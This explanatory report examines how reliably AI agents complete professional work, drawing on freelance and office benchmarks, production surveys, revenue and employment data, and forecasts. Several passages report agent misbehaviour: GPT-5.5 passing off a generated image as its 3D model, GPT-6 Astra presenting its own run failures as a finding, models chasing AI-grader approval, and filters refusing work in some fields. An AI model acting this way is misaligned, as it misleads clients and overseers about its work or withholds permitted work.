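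Trials avoid these problems but have others. By the time METR published its second set of results in February 2026, the tools it had begun testing in August were out of date. People also need time to learn how to use agents, and the developers in the first trial varied in their experience with AI.

The largest limitation is that a trial can only include tasks that developers are willing to do with or without AI. This excludes projects like the Bun port, which nobody would attempt by hand. If agents are most valuable for such projects, a trial will miss much of their value however carefully METR runs it. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole trial would prevent developers from holding back particular tasks, but METR expects that even fewer of the enthusiasts would then agree to take part.

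## How often do agents complete whole projects to a professional standard?

Several groups have measured how often agents succeed by giving them a fixed set of jobs and judging every result. On 240 freelance projects, the best agent matched or beat the paid professional 2.5% of the time in October 2025 and 15.8% in July 2026. On shorter office tasks that came with all the necessary information, the best model had already reached 74% by February 2026.

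Both figures concern checked delegation. Neither test measures whether an agent could hold the professional's job.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the freelance test, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built with the data company Scale AI. The researchers recruited 358 experienced freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past projects for an average of $41 each. After several rounds of review, they kept 240 projects, including a few dozen from other sources.

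Each project has a brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. In one project, the task is to make an animated advertisement for a tree-care company, with only a voice recording supplied. In another, it is to produce a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Some very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

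The researchers first tried grading each project against a detailed checklist, but a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. They switched to an overall judgement, in which three people compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

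Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. But two judges who each accepted 2.5% of the projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The reported agreement is therefore weak evidence that judges agree about work that is almost good enough, and agents now produce more of that work. Outsiders can inspect only 10 of the projects. Epoch AI, which reviews the quality of such tests, lists its verdict on the *RLI* as "Not enough info".

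The test also covers only part of the freelance market. It leaves out physical work, work that involves talking to clients, work whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's search ranking), and programming on the parts of a website that users don't see. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the test leans towards multimedia because the judges must be able to see or hear the result. Agents have progressed furthest in programming, so the automation rate would probably be higher if the test included more of it.

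### From 2.5% to 15.8%

The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the July 2026 results: 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8%, or about 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5. An earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 is still cited. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* traces it to the 218 evaluations that were finished at the time. If the model had failed all 22 remaining projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The July results don't cover newer models such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

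Some of the increase comes from giving agents more time, better tools and feedback. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the software they needed. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and, for jobs that needed it, a powerful graphics processor. A second agent criticized each result as a demanding client would, and the agent doing the project kept revising until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety added the critic because agents tend to overrate their own work.

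But the models clearly improved too. Claude Opus 4.5 already had far more time and software than the agents tested at launch, but scored only 3.75%. Fable 5 did almost twice as well as Opus 4.8 under similar July conditions, although it had a larger budget to cover its higher price.

That budget was $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. On a $200 project, an agent that spent the whole $150 would have to succeed at least 75% of the time to save the client money, even if checking the result cost nothing. A client therefore can't save money by giving every project to an agent that succeeds on 15.8% of them. Using the agent would save money only on larger projects, or for clients who can predict which projects it will get right.

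How long a freelance project takes a person doesn't indicate whether an agent can complete it. On METR's software tasks, agents succeed less often as the human time increases, but on the freelance projects their success rates stayed flat or rose slightly. The Center for AI Safety gives the example of transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly but agents can't. Agents can also finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours. So even if METR's trend continues, it won't show when agents will be able to do a given kind of freelance work.

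### What goes wrong, and why AI judges miss it

Early agents often failed in obvious ways. Scale Labs found poor quality in 45.6% of failed projects and incomplete work, such as a video that broke off early, in 35.7%. Technical faults, such as empty or corrupt files, affected 17.6%, and 14.8% had parts that didn't match, such as a house whose design changed from one picture to the next. Some projects had more than one fault. The few successes were mostly in producing sound effects, logos, advertisements and reports, separating vocals from music, and finding data.

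Newer agents' failures are harder to see. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with its rectangular stone replaced by a pointed oval one. Fable 5's ring looks much better than earlier AI models' rings, but the prongs that hold the stone are crude. The Center for AI Safety judged that Fable 5's ring, tree-care advertisement and bathroom design would not pass as finished work.

GPT-5.5's version of the bathroom was both poor and misleading. The agent delivered an attractive picture that was supposed to show its 3D model of the room, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The model itself was misshapen and had no surface textures.

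Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept the work. The center adjusted the judge's strictness until its acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%. On two newer models, the judge was too lenient. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, about 2.9 times the human rate of 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, about 2.3 times the human rate of 8.33%. It still ranked all the models in roughly the right order.

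An AI judge has much the same weaknesses as the agents it grades. To catch the fake picture, a judge must open the 3D project in the right program and look at the model from several sides. If it can't operate the program reliably, it will rely on the picture.

The critic may have made the problem worse. An agent that revises its work until an AI critic approves it will remove the faults an AI can detect, but may leave those only a person would notice. Newer models may be especially good at getting this approval. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra is "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", whether or not the user wanted it. A company that replaces its human reviewers with a second agent risks accepting far more bad work than it realises, particularly just after it switches to a better model.

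### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI tested agents on its own work. The October 2026 round included six models and 11 tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). For each task, Epoch AI wrote a rubric listing what it would expect from an employee doing the same work. An agent's score is the share of the rubric that its work satisfies, and 100% means Epoch AI would be happy to hand the task over to the agent.

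Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. They still count this as failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected every result or sent it back for changes.

A small trial run before a larger study shows why. GPT-6 Astra had to test several AI models, but it set the limit on how much text they could produce too low. In 22% of the runs, the models reached the limit before giving any answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

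A report like that could earn points for a sensible question, working code and clear writing. But its main finding would still be false, and a reader who trusted it would be worse off than one who had never seen it. To fix it, someone would have to notice that the missing answers were suspicious, which takes much of the expertise the agent was supposed to replace. They would then have to find the limit, raise it, repeat the runs and rewrite the conclusions.

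The remaining 35% may also be harder than the first 65%. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic in Epoch AI's style, with many examples to learn from, it crammed in too much information, while a human designer given the same assignment produced a clean, simple chart.

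Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch AI's staff now use it for some of that work. Epoch AI then removed the task from the test. This makes sense for a test of what agents can't yet do, but the average score therefore understates how much of Epoch AI's work they can do. If Epoch AI removes every task that agents master, the score can stay low even as agents take over more of the work.

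In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six recent models, whose work was again graded by hand. None met Epoch AI's bar on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor, but not of an employee, at analysing a data center. In research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is another reason not to use them as graders.

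Epoch AI's bar applies to individual pieces of work. An agent that met it on every task would pass a demanding test of delegated work that a person checks, but this would not show it meets the employee standard.

### Office tasks

Agents look far more capable on GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and take a professional about seven hours on average. In one task, the agent plays a supervisor at a private investigation firm and has to turn two field reports into a single report on an insurance claim. Experts compare the agent's result with a professional's and say which they prefer.

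In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of these comparisons and tied another 14%, according to Brand and Burnham. The ordinary GPT-5.2 won or tied 71%, but never scored above 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The kind of work probably explains most of this gap. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks, which suit language models, whereas the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects often require video, 3D models or sound, with many small details that all have to be right. Generous grading of unfinished work can't explain the gap, because both tests compare the agent's finished work with a professional's.

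When models lost on GDPval, it was seldom because they got facts wrong. In One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, Mollick notes that they lost mainly because they formatted their work poorly or didn't follow the instructions exactly, and that they were improving quickly in both areas. OpenAI now uses GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer assignments. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

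GDPval, however, gives the agent all the information it needs, and finding information is a large part of most office jobs. SemiAnalysis built a competing test, GDPx, in which agents must find the information themselves. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. In the finance example in Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, a fund is buying most of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent must find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files.

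Claude Opus 5.5, the best model at the launch in early November, completed 12% of the work at about $51 per task. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken first place.

These scores slightly understate what the models can do, because safety filters made some of them refuse work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Without those three fields, GPT-6 Astra would have led the first ranking. The filters don't explain the zeros in law, though. SemiAnalysis also chose difficult fields because it expects AI to earn the most there. GDPx and GDPval therefore differ in difficulty as well as in how much context they give the agent, so missing context alone can't explain the gap between 12% and 74%.

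### Partial credit and full acceptance

Scores also depend heavily on whether unfinished work earns credit. The table compares scores with and without that credit on OSWorld 2.0, the test of computer use, and on Epoch AI's tasks.

| Test | Model | Average share of requirements met | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0, December 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 77.7% | 44.3% |
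| Epoch AI's work, November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 65% | None |
| Epoch AI's work, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | About 82% | None |

The third column suggests that agents can do most of the work, and the last column suggests that they can do little or none of it. Both can be true because missed requirements compound, just as mistakes do over the steps of a long task. If an agent has an independent 65% chance of meeting each of a project's 20 requirements, it will meet all 20 about once in 5,500 projects. At 90% it will complete 12% of the projects, and at 98% it will complete 67%. Real requirements aren't independent, because an agent that understands a job will tend to get many of them right together. Even so, agents can improve for a long time before clients can use their work as it is, and then a small further improvement makes a large difference.

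Partial credit is the better measure of how useful an agent is under supervision, because a person can take over a half-finished draft and correct it. When someone hands an agent a whole project and checks the result, and repairs are expensive, the rate of full acceptance is more informative.

Companies often advertise partial-credit scores. Agents' Last Exam has 122 multi-step professional assignments. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on the test's partial-credit measure, at about 5% of the cost per task. Fable 5.2's score excluded nine assignments on which a fallback model was used. The lead is not evidence that Astra finishes more assignments than Fable 5.2, and Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's tasks.

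Relative ratings can hide the same problem, because a model can win most of its comparisons without producing anything a manager would accept. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's test of business tasks, models met all the criteria on 3% of tasks in June 2026. In September, Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) listed ratings of 1662 for Fable 5.1 and 1562 for GPT-6 Astra. If these work like chess ratings, Fable 5.1 would win about 64% of direct comparisons.

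Other tests are stricter. On Harvey LAB-AA, a set of legal assignments, the work must meet every requirement, and a single invented citation reduces the score to zero. IBTimes UK reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2. On AA-AnalystAgent, which asks questions about real spreadsheets and reports, Astra was correct on all five attempts for 62.5% of the questions. This figure is useful for judging work that nobody will check, because someone who doesn't check the answer can't tell a good attempt from a bad one.

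### What the tests leave out

All of these tests stop when the agent hands in its work. If the task were to build a new payment page for a web shop, the test would end before any customer used it. A freelancer who gets a vague brief can also ask the client what it means, show a draft and make changes. Brand and Burnham note that the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and a similar test called APEX-Agents allow none of this. The agent gets one set of instructions and submits one set of files, with no colleagues to consult and no company policies to keep in mind.

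Some of these omissions make the agents look better than they are, since they don't have to keep a client happy or deal with the consequences of a mistake three months later. But the lack of feedback probably makes them look worse. In 2025, Upwork tested agents on more than 300 fairly simple jobs from its marketplace. When expert freelancers reviewed the agents' work and told them what to fix, the share of jobs completed rose by up to 70% in relative terms (for example, from 30% to about 50%). The models are now old, but the result suggests that agents could have completed many of the projects they failed if an expert had pointed out their mistakes. The client would still need the expert, but for much less time.

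Brand and Burnham expect that even agents with very high scores would change jobs more than replace them. Workers would spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do.

### Can the growth continue?

The automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in about eight months, from 2.5% to 15.8%. Forecasts of future rates depend mostly on the assumed shape of the growth. The table extends the increase in three ways.

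| Assumption | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| The rate gains the same number of percentage points each month | Spring 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| The odds of success grow at a constant rate, which gives an S-shaped curve | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
| The rate keeps doubling every three months | December 2026 | Early 2027 |

Two results aren't enough to tell which curve is right, and neither result is precise. If the projects were a random sample of freelance work, the 2.5% could easily be anything from 1% to 5%, and the 15.8% anything from 12% to 21%. The early agents also worked under a tight time limit. The increase is about fourfold if measured from Opus 4.5's 3.75% instead.

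Steady doubling is the least plausible assumption, because a score above 15% can double at most twice. The S-shaped curve is more natural, and scores on at least one other test have risen that quickly. On APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law, the top score was 30% in February 2026. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%, but the test has since been revised, which may account for some of the gain.

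However, projecting with an S-shaped curve assumes that the remaining projects are like the finished ones, only harder. Agents succeeded first with sound effects, logos and reports, for which good generative tools already existed. Many of the remaining projects require them to operate design software precisely and to see what is wrong with the result. If those skills improve slowly, the automation rate could stall well below 50%, but if they improve together, many kinds of project could become acceptable at about the same time. Even the slowest of the three projections reaches 90% within Karpathy's decade, but only for projects that come with a complete brief and end on delivery.

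## If agents work, why is the economic effect still modest?

Companies and consumers are now spending on AI at a rate of well over $100 billion a year, and programming agents account for much of the recent growth. But most companies that use agents give them only short jobs and check the results, and economy-wide productivity statistics show no clear effect so far.

One explanation is that agents already work well enough, but companies need years to reorganize around them. The other is that agents still lack much of what a job requires, especially knowledge of a particular company and its customers. The time needed to reorganize probably explains why so many companies hardly use agents. But even the most enthusiastic users still have to check and correct them, which has more to do with what the agents lack than with slow reorganization.

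### Agents in production

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) conducted the most detailed survey of agents in regular use, *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed the developers of 86 systems in production or pilot use. Some of these systems had a few hundred users, and others had more than a million a day.

In the survey, 68% of agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. A coding agent such as Codex can make hundreds of tool calls in a row, but the developers deliberately limited their agents, mostly to keep them reliable.

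In 16 of the 20 interviews, the team had also fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent, for example, helps clinicians get insurers to approve treatments. It looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It does each step on its own, but it can't choose a different approach to the case. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in a sealed-off test environment where automated checks examined all its output.

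People did most of the checking. About 74% of the survey's respondents relied on experts, operators or users to check results. Around half used a second language model to judge results, usually alongside people. Teams also limited the damage an agent could do. One agent, for example, investigates faults in live software and writes reports, but can't change anything itself. These agents therefore meet the standards of supervised use and checked delegation, but few come near unchecked completion.

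The developers were generally satisfied, and 83% of those who had considered other ways to do the same work preferred the agent. Most had built their agents to raise productivity, often in finance, technology or corporate services. Interviewed teams said that even agents that took minutes were about ten times as fast as people. But only 39% had compared their agent with existing software or human work, so the survey is better evidence that developers were satisfied with their agents than that the agents produced savings.

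The survey also can't show how many projects fail. The researchers received 306 responses but based these results on the 86 whose systems were in production or pilot use, and they think respondents came disproportionately from their own professional networks. The data are also at least a year old. Companies may well let newer models run longer between human checks, though Pan and colleagues think frequent checks could remain a deliberate design choice.

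### How many companies benefit

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, cites a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 88% of respondents said their organization used AI in at least one part of the business. But in nearly every business function, fewer than one organization in ten had moved agents beyond trials to large-scale use. Even in IT, around two thirds didn't use agents at all. Technology companies were well ahead, with 24% using agents at scale in software engineering.

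Among organizations that used AI, 64% of respondents said it had improved innovation, but only 36% said it had improved profits, and about as many saw no effect on profits. These answers are opinions, and they cover all uses of AI, not just agents. Studies of particular tasks have found productivity gains of about 15% in customer support and 26% in software development. These gains are smaller when averaged over a whole company. If customer support makes up a fifth of a firm's work, a 15% gain there raises overall productivity by about 3%.

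The most widely quoted figure is much bleaker. In *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report from Project NANDA at MIT, Challapally and colleagues wrote that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. Many news stories turned this into a claim that 95% of pilot projects fail.

The report drew on interviews at 52 organizations, 153 survey responses from senior leaders and a review of more than 300 publicly announced projects. It found that 60% of organizations had looked into specialised AI tools, 20% had tried one in a pilot, and 5% had put one into use with a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The 5% is a share of all the organizations, including the 80% that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, one in four succeeded. The report also relied on what users and executives said to judge whether a tool had succeeded, and its headline figure left out general-purpose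 chatbots, which 40% of organizations had successfully adopted. The report is decent evidence that specialised AI projects often stalled in early 2025, but the 95% figure greatly exaggerates how often pilots failed, and the report is weak evidence about the agents of 2026.

### Revenue, productivity and jobs

Customer spending is better evidence of usefulness than executives' statements. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, extrapolated to a full year, rose from $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. It suggests that coding agents crossed a critical threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. The combined figures are approximate because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its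 share.

You and Bye also cite an estimate of nearly $200 billion a year for the whole generative AI market, and put the industry at around a thousandth of the world economy. Even if customers got five dollars' worth of benefit for every dollar they spent, the total benefit would be about half a percent of the world's output, built up over several years. A gain of that size could be hard to detect in growth statistics, even if the technology were very useful to the people who pay for it.

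Those statistics also miss some of the benefit. Stanford HAI reports experiments that asked Americans how much they would need to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. In early 2026 the average was $125 per user, which adds up to about $172 billion a year, and the median was $11.40. Most of these tools are free or nearly free, so little of that value appears in GDP. Epoch AI estimates that the official figures understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out value created by chip designers, mainly Nvidia. That gain comes from building AI, however, and doesn't show that agents have made other companies more productive. Stanford HAI describes the evidence on economy-wide productivity as "early and mixed".

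The effects on jobs are easier to see in particular occupations. Call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, October 2026). The decline coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but it is small for work that chatbots seem well suited to. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Many technology companies were cutting back on hiring anyway, so AI may not be responsible for all of the drop.

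Counts of layoffs are harder to interpret. *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026), from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), cites figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas showing that companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. That count may be too high, because companies can blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway, or too low, because it leaves out jobs that disappear when companies stop replacing people who leave. It is also small compared with the more than one million people US employers lay off in a typical month. CAIS acknowledges that its dashboard leaves out the jobs that AI creates and the people who find new work.

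### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case that diffusion is slow in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish several stages: inventing a method, building products with it, adopting those products, and changing organizations to profit from them. Better models speed up the early stages. The later ones depend on how quickly people change their habits, companies change their procedures, and governments change their rules.

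Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and their main historical example is electricity. For almost 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity. Factory owners gained little by simply replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they redesigned the whole factory around production lines.

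An agent can fix a bug that charges a web shop's customers twice today because a programmer already has a way to test and accept the fix. Having an agent handle the shop's refunds would take far more work, and a more intelligent model would do little to reduce it. Someone has to connect the agent to the bank's systems, decide who pays for a wrong refund, and find other work for the staff who used to handle refunds.

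Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had problems of this kind. Old software and security rules limited what their agents could do. Switching to a newer model could also break an agent that the team had carefully adjusted to the old one, and one team had to keep the old models running alongside the new.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also expects the economic effect to lag behind what models can do, but by a few years rather than the decades the Princeton authors expect. In an early 2026 interview, published by Patel as *Dario Amodei*, he said he expected "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years. If he is right, the modest effect in 2026 reflects only a brief delay.

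### The case for missing context

A 2025 essay from Epoch AI is about why people still write their own emails, even though language models could already write a decent one faster than any person. Most emails take far less than an hour, which was roughly the best AI time horizon then. The author went through emails he had received and worked out what had kept AI from answering them.

| Email | What the AI lacked |
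|---|---|
| An offer to talk about a possible job | Whether the author was interested, and when he was free |
| A follow-up on an earlier conversation | What the two people had said |
| A request for feedback on someone's work | Expertise in that particular topic |
| A question about working in Epoch AI's field | Knowledge of how Epoch AI works on the inside |

Access to a calendar solves part of the first problem. The second is much harder, since the AI would need a record of in-person conversations. Recording them would raise security and privacy problems, and many people would object. The AI would also have to know which opportunities the author cares about and how he likes to write to different people.

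The web shop has the same difficulty. A customer asks for a refund three weeks after the deadline, which the written policy doesn't allow. But the owner promised her the refund by phone, and she also runs a café that orders from the shop every month. An agent that has read every file the shop owns would write a polite, well-worded refusal, and the shop might lose its best customer.

Epoch AI also points out that jobs are hard to divide. Although all work could in principle be broken into one-second tasks, each task makes sense only to someone who knows the others, so an agent that is good at every task may still be unable to do the job.

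Patel (2026) similarly says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that it is naive to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can automate all office work, because the models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their productivity. Amodei is less worried. He told Patel that models are already very good at learning and adapting within a very long text they are given. That helps if somebody has written down the relevant facts, which nobody did for the owner's phone call.

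The two explanations overlap, because companies can supply much of the missing context by recording more of what they do and giving agents access to it, which is the kind of slow reorganization that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But companies can't easily record tacit knowledge, which experienced people have but can't explain. An agent would have to learn it on the job, as a new employee does.

### Would new companies pull ahead?

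If slow reorganization is the main obstacle, new companies should have a large advantage. An accounting firm founded in 2026 has no old procedures to replace, so it could build everything around agents and undercut established firms. If missing context is the main obstacle, the new firm's agents will run into the same limits as everyone else's. Established firms may even do better, because their staff know the clients.

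The available figures test this only indirectly. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits 80 billion* reports that 34 AI start-ups earn close to $80 billion a year between them. Anthropic and OpenAI earn 89% of that, which leaves less than $9 billion for the other 32. Some of those have grown quickly, and Cognition, which sells a coding agent, is among those earning more than $500 million. But these companies sell AI, so their revenue doesn't show whether a firm that uses agents can take business from ordinary accountants, insurers or shops. There is little sign of that happening on a large scale so far, which is weak evidence that slow reorganization isn't the whole explanation. It is weak because programming agents have been this capable for about a year, and a new firm needs longer than that to win many clients.

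Organizations that are eager to use agents provide a better test. Epoch AI understands the models well and has tried to automate its own work, but it would have rejected or sent back everything the agents produced in its October 2026 test. At OpenAI, people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its researchers' agents completed. Neither organization has reluctant managers or is ignorant of the technology, so the obstacle must be mostly the agents themselves or the difficulty of telling them what the work requires.

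The same organizations also show how fast use can spread when there are few obstacles. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. The researchers don't pay those prices, so they have less reason than customers to limit their use. Most companies use agents far less, and slow diffusion is the natural explanation. If every company caught up with OpenAI, agents would have a much larger economic effect even if the models didn't improve, though people would still be supervising them.

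Agents have spread furthest in programming, which fits both explanations. Technology companies adopt new tools early, but a program's files also contain much of the context an agent needs, and tests reveal many mistakes within minutes. The agent that seeks insurers' approval lacks these advantages, and Pan and colleagues note that its developers learn of some mistakes only through financial losses or delays for patients.

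### Faster progress, slower revenue growth

In November 2026, revenue growth and AI progress seemed to diverge. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) asked Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, why revenue growth was slowing if, by METR's account, AI progress had become about twice as fast.

Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, about 50% more than in the previous quarter, after quarterly growth as high as 140% earlier in the year. OpenAI slowed more abruptly. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its forecast.

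Even after slowing, Anthropic's growth of 50% a quarter is enough to multiply its revenue fivefold in a year. OpenAI's stall is more significant.

Falling prices explain part of the modest economic effect. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the price companies effectively pay per token fell 41% between March and September, according to Ramp, a company that handles business spending. Customers would have had to buy 69% more tokens to keep sellers' revenue level. If Anthropic's prices fell at that pace, its 50% quarterly revenue growth means it sold nearly twice as many tokens as in the previous quarter. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) adds that the cost of renting AI chips rose during the year while token prices fell, so demand for computing power had evidently not collapsed.

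Lower prices should also attract new uses, and until recently they did. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which total consumption of a resource rises because it becomes cheaper to use. AI investors counted on a strong version of it, in which use grows so much that total spending rises too. Freedom Bunker's *It's Very Clear In The Data* (2026) quotes Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, as saying that this stopped happening during the autumn. He says this is because the models are already intelligent enough for much of the work companies buy them for. If a "120 IQ model" can do the accounting, a company gains little by paying for a model with an IQ of 150.

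Companies are shifting some of their AI use to cheaper models or their own systems, which lowers the leading laboratories' revenue without necessarily reducing the amount of work that agents do. Bloomberg Opinion cites a September survey of 200 companies in which cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, handled more than a third of AI use, up from 23% a year before. Microsoft and Meta have also replaced some of their internal use of Claude with their own systems.

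In the same interview, the investor Garry Tan gave an answer closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's. He thinks society's capacity to absorb AI has more or less reached a limit while the models keep improving.

Ramp's data don't fit that answer very well. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *AI* (2026), Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, told Axios that the companies that use AI most are slowing their spending fastest. If slow adoption were the main cause, these companies should be the last to slow down, because they have reorganized the most. They seem to have learned to get the same work done with cheaper models, and to have found too few new uses to offset the savings. This would make sense if more intelligence alone no longer lets agents do much new work, and the remaining work needs better context or greater reliability.

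The quality of particular models matters too. The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed OpenAI's stall largely on the weak reception of GPT-6.2, after sales had surged with GPT-6 in September. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #192* that Anthropic's growth picked up again after it released Claude Opus 5.5. Customers evidently still pay for a better model when they find it more useful, though higher benchmark scores don't always make a model more useful. Glyman's evidence covers only about two months, and he acknowledges that a new family of models could make spending grow again.

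## How have the forecasts fared, and who has changed their mind?

Predictions about agents for 2025 were mostly too optimistic, while some careful predictions for 2026 were too cautious, at least for programming. Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within three months of the October 2025 interview. Others revised their forecasts in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Several well-known forecasters now think AI may take over AI research within a year or two.

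### Predictions for 2025

Altman's forecast that agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 failed under the employee standard. McKinsey's survey from that year found few organizations using agents on a large scale. But Altman said only that it might happen, and someone who counts a customer service agent as part of the workforce could judge the forecast more favorably.

Dario Amodei made a more precise forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. He said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. The six months ended in September, and in November Karpathy was still doing about 80% of his coding without agents. He is only one programmer, but Amodei's forecast was clearly too early for the profession as a whole. For the keenest users, it was off by months rather than years.

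The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of usefulness. A programmer who dictates every function to an agent and corrects each one is still supervising it, even though the AI writes all the code.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI automates coding, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable quantities progressed in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. Correcting only for the 65% pace would put the step from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July 2026 they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

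### Predictions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra of METR erred in the other direction. On 14 January 2026, the best measured time horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. She gave a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. The long-run trend alone would have given slightly less than 20 hours.

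Then, in February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, first published in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra noted that the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. It no longer seemed plausible to Cotra that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and Cotra now guessed that their time horizon would exceed 100 hours by then.

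METR's November update suggests a year-end time horizon between the two forecasts. By September, public models could finish tasks that take people about a working week, so they had reached the top of Cotra's January range three months early. If their horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will be close to 80 hours at the end of the year. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks. A result above the range should happen one time in five, so a single miss doesn't prove that the range was too narrow.

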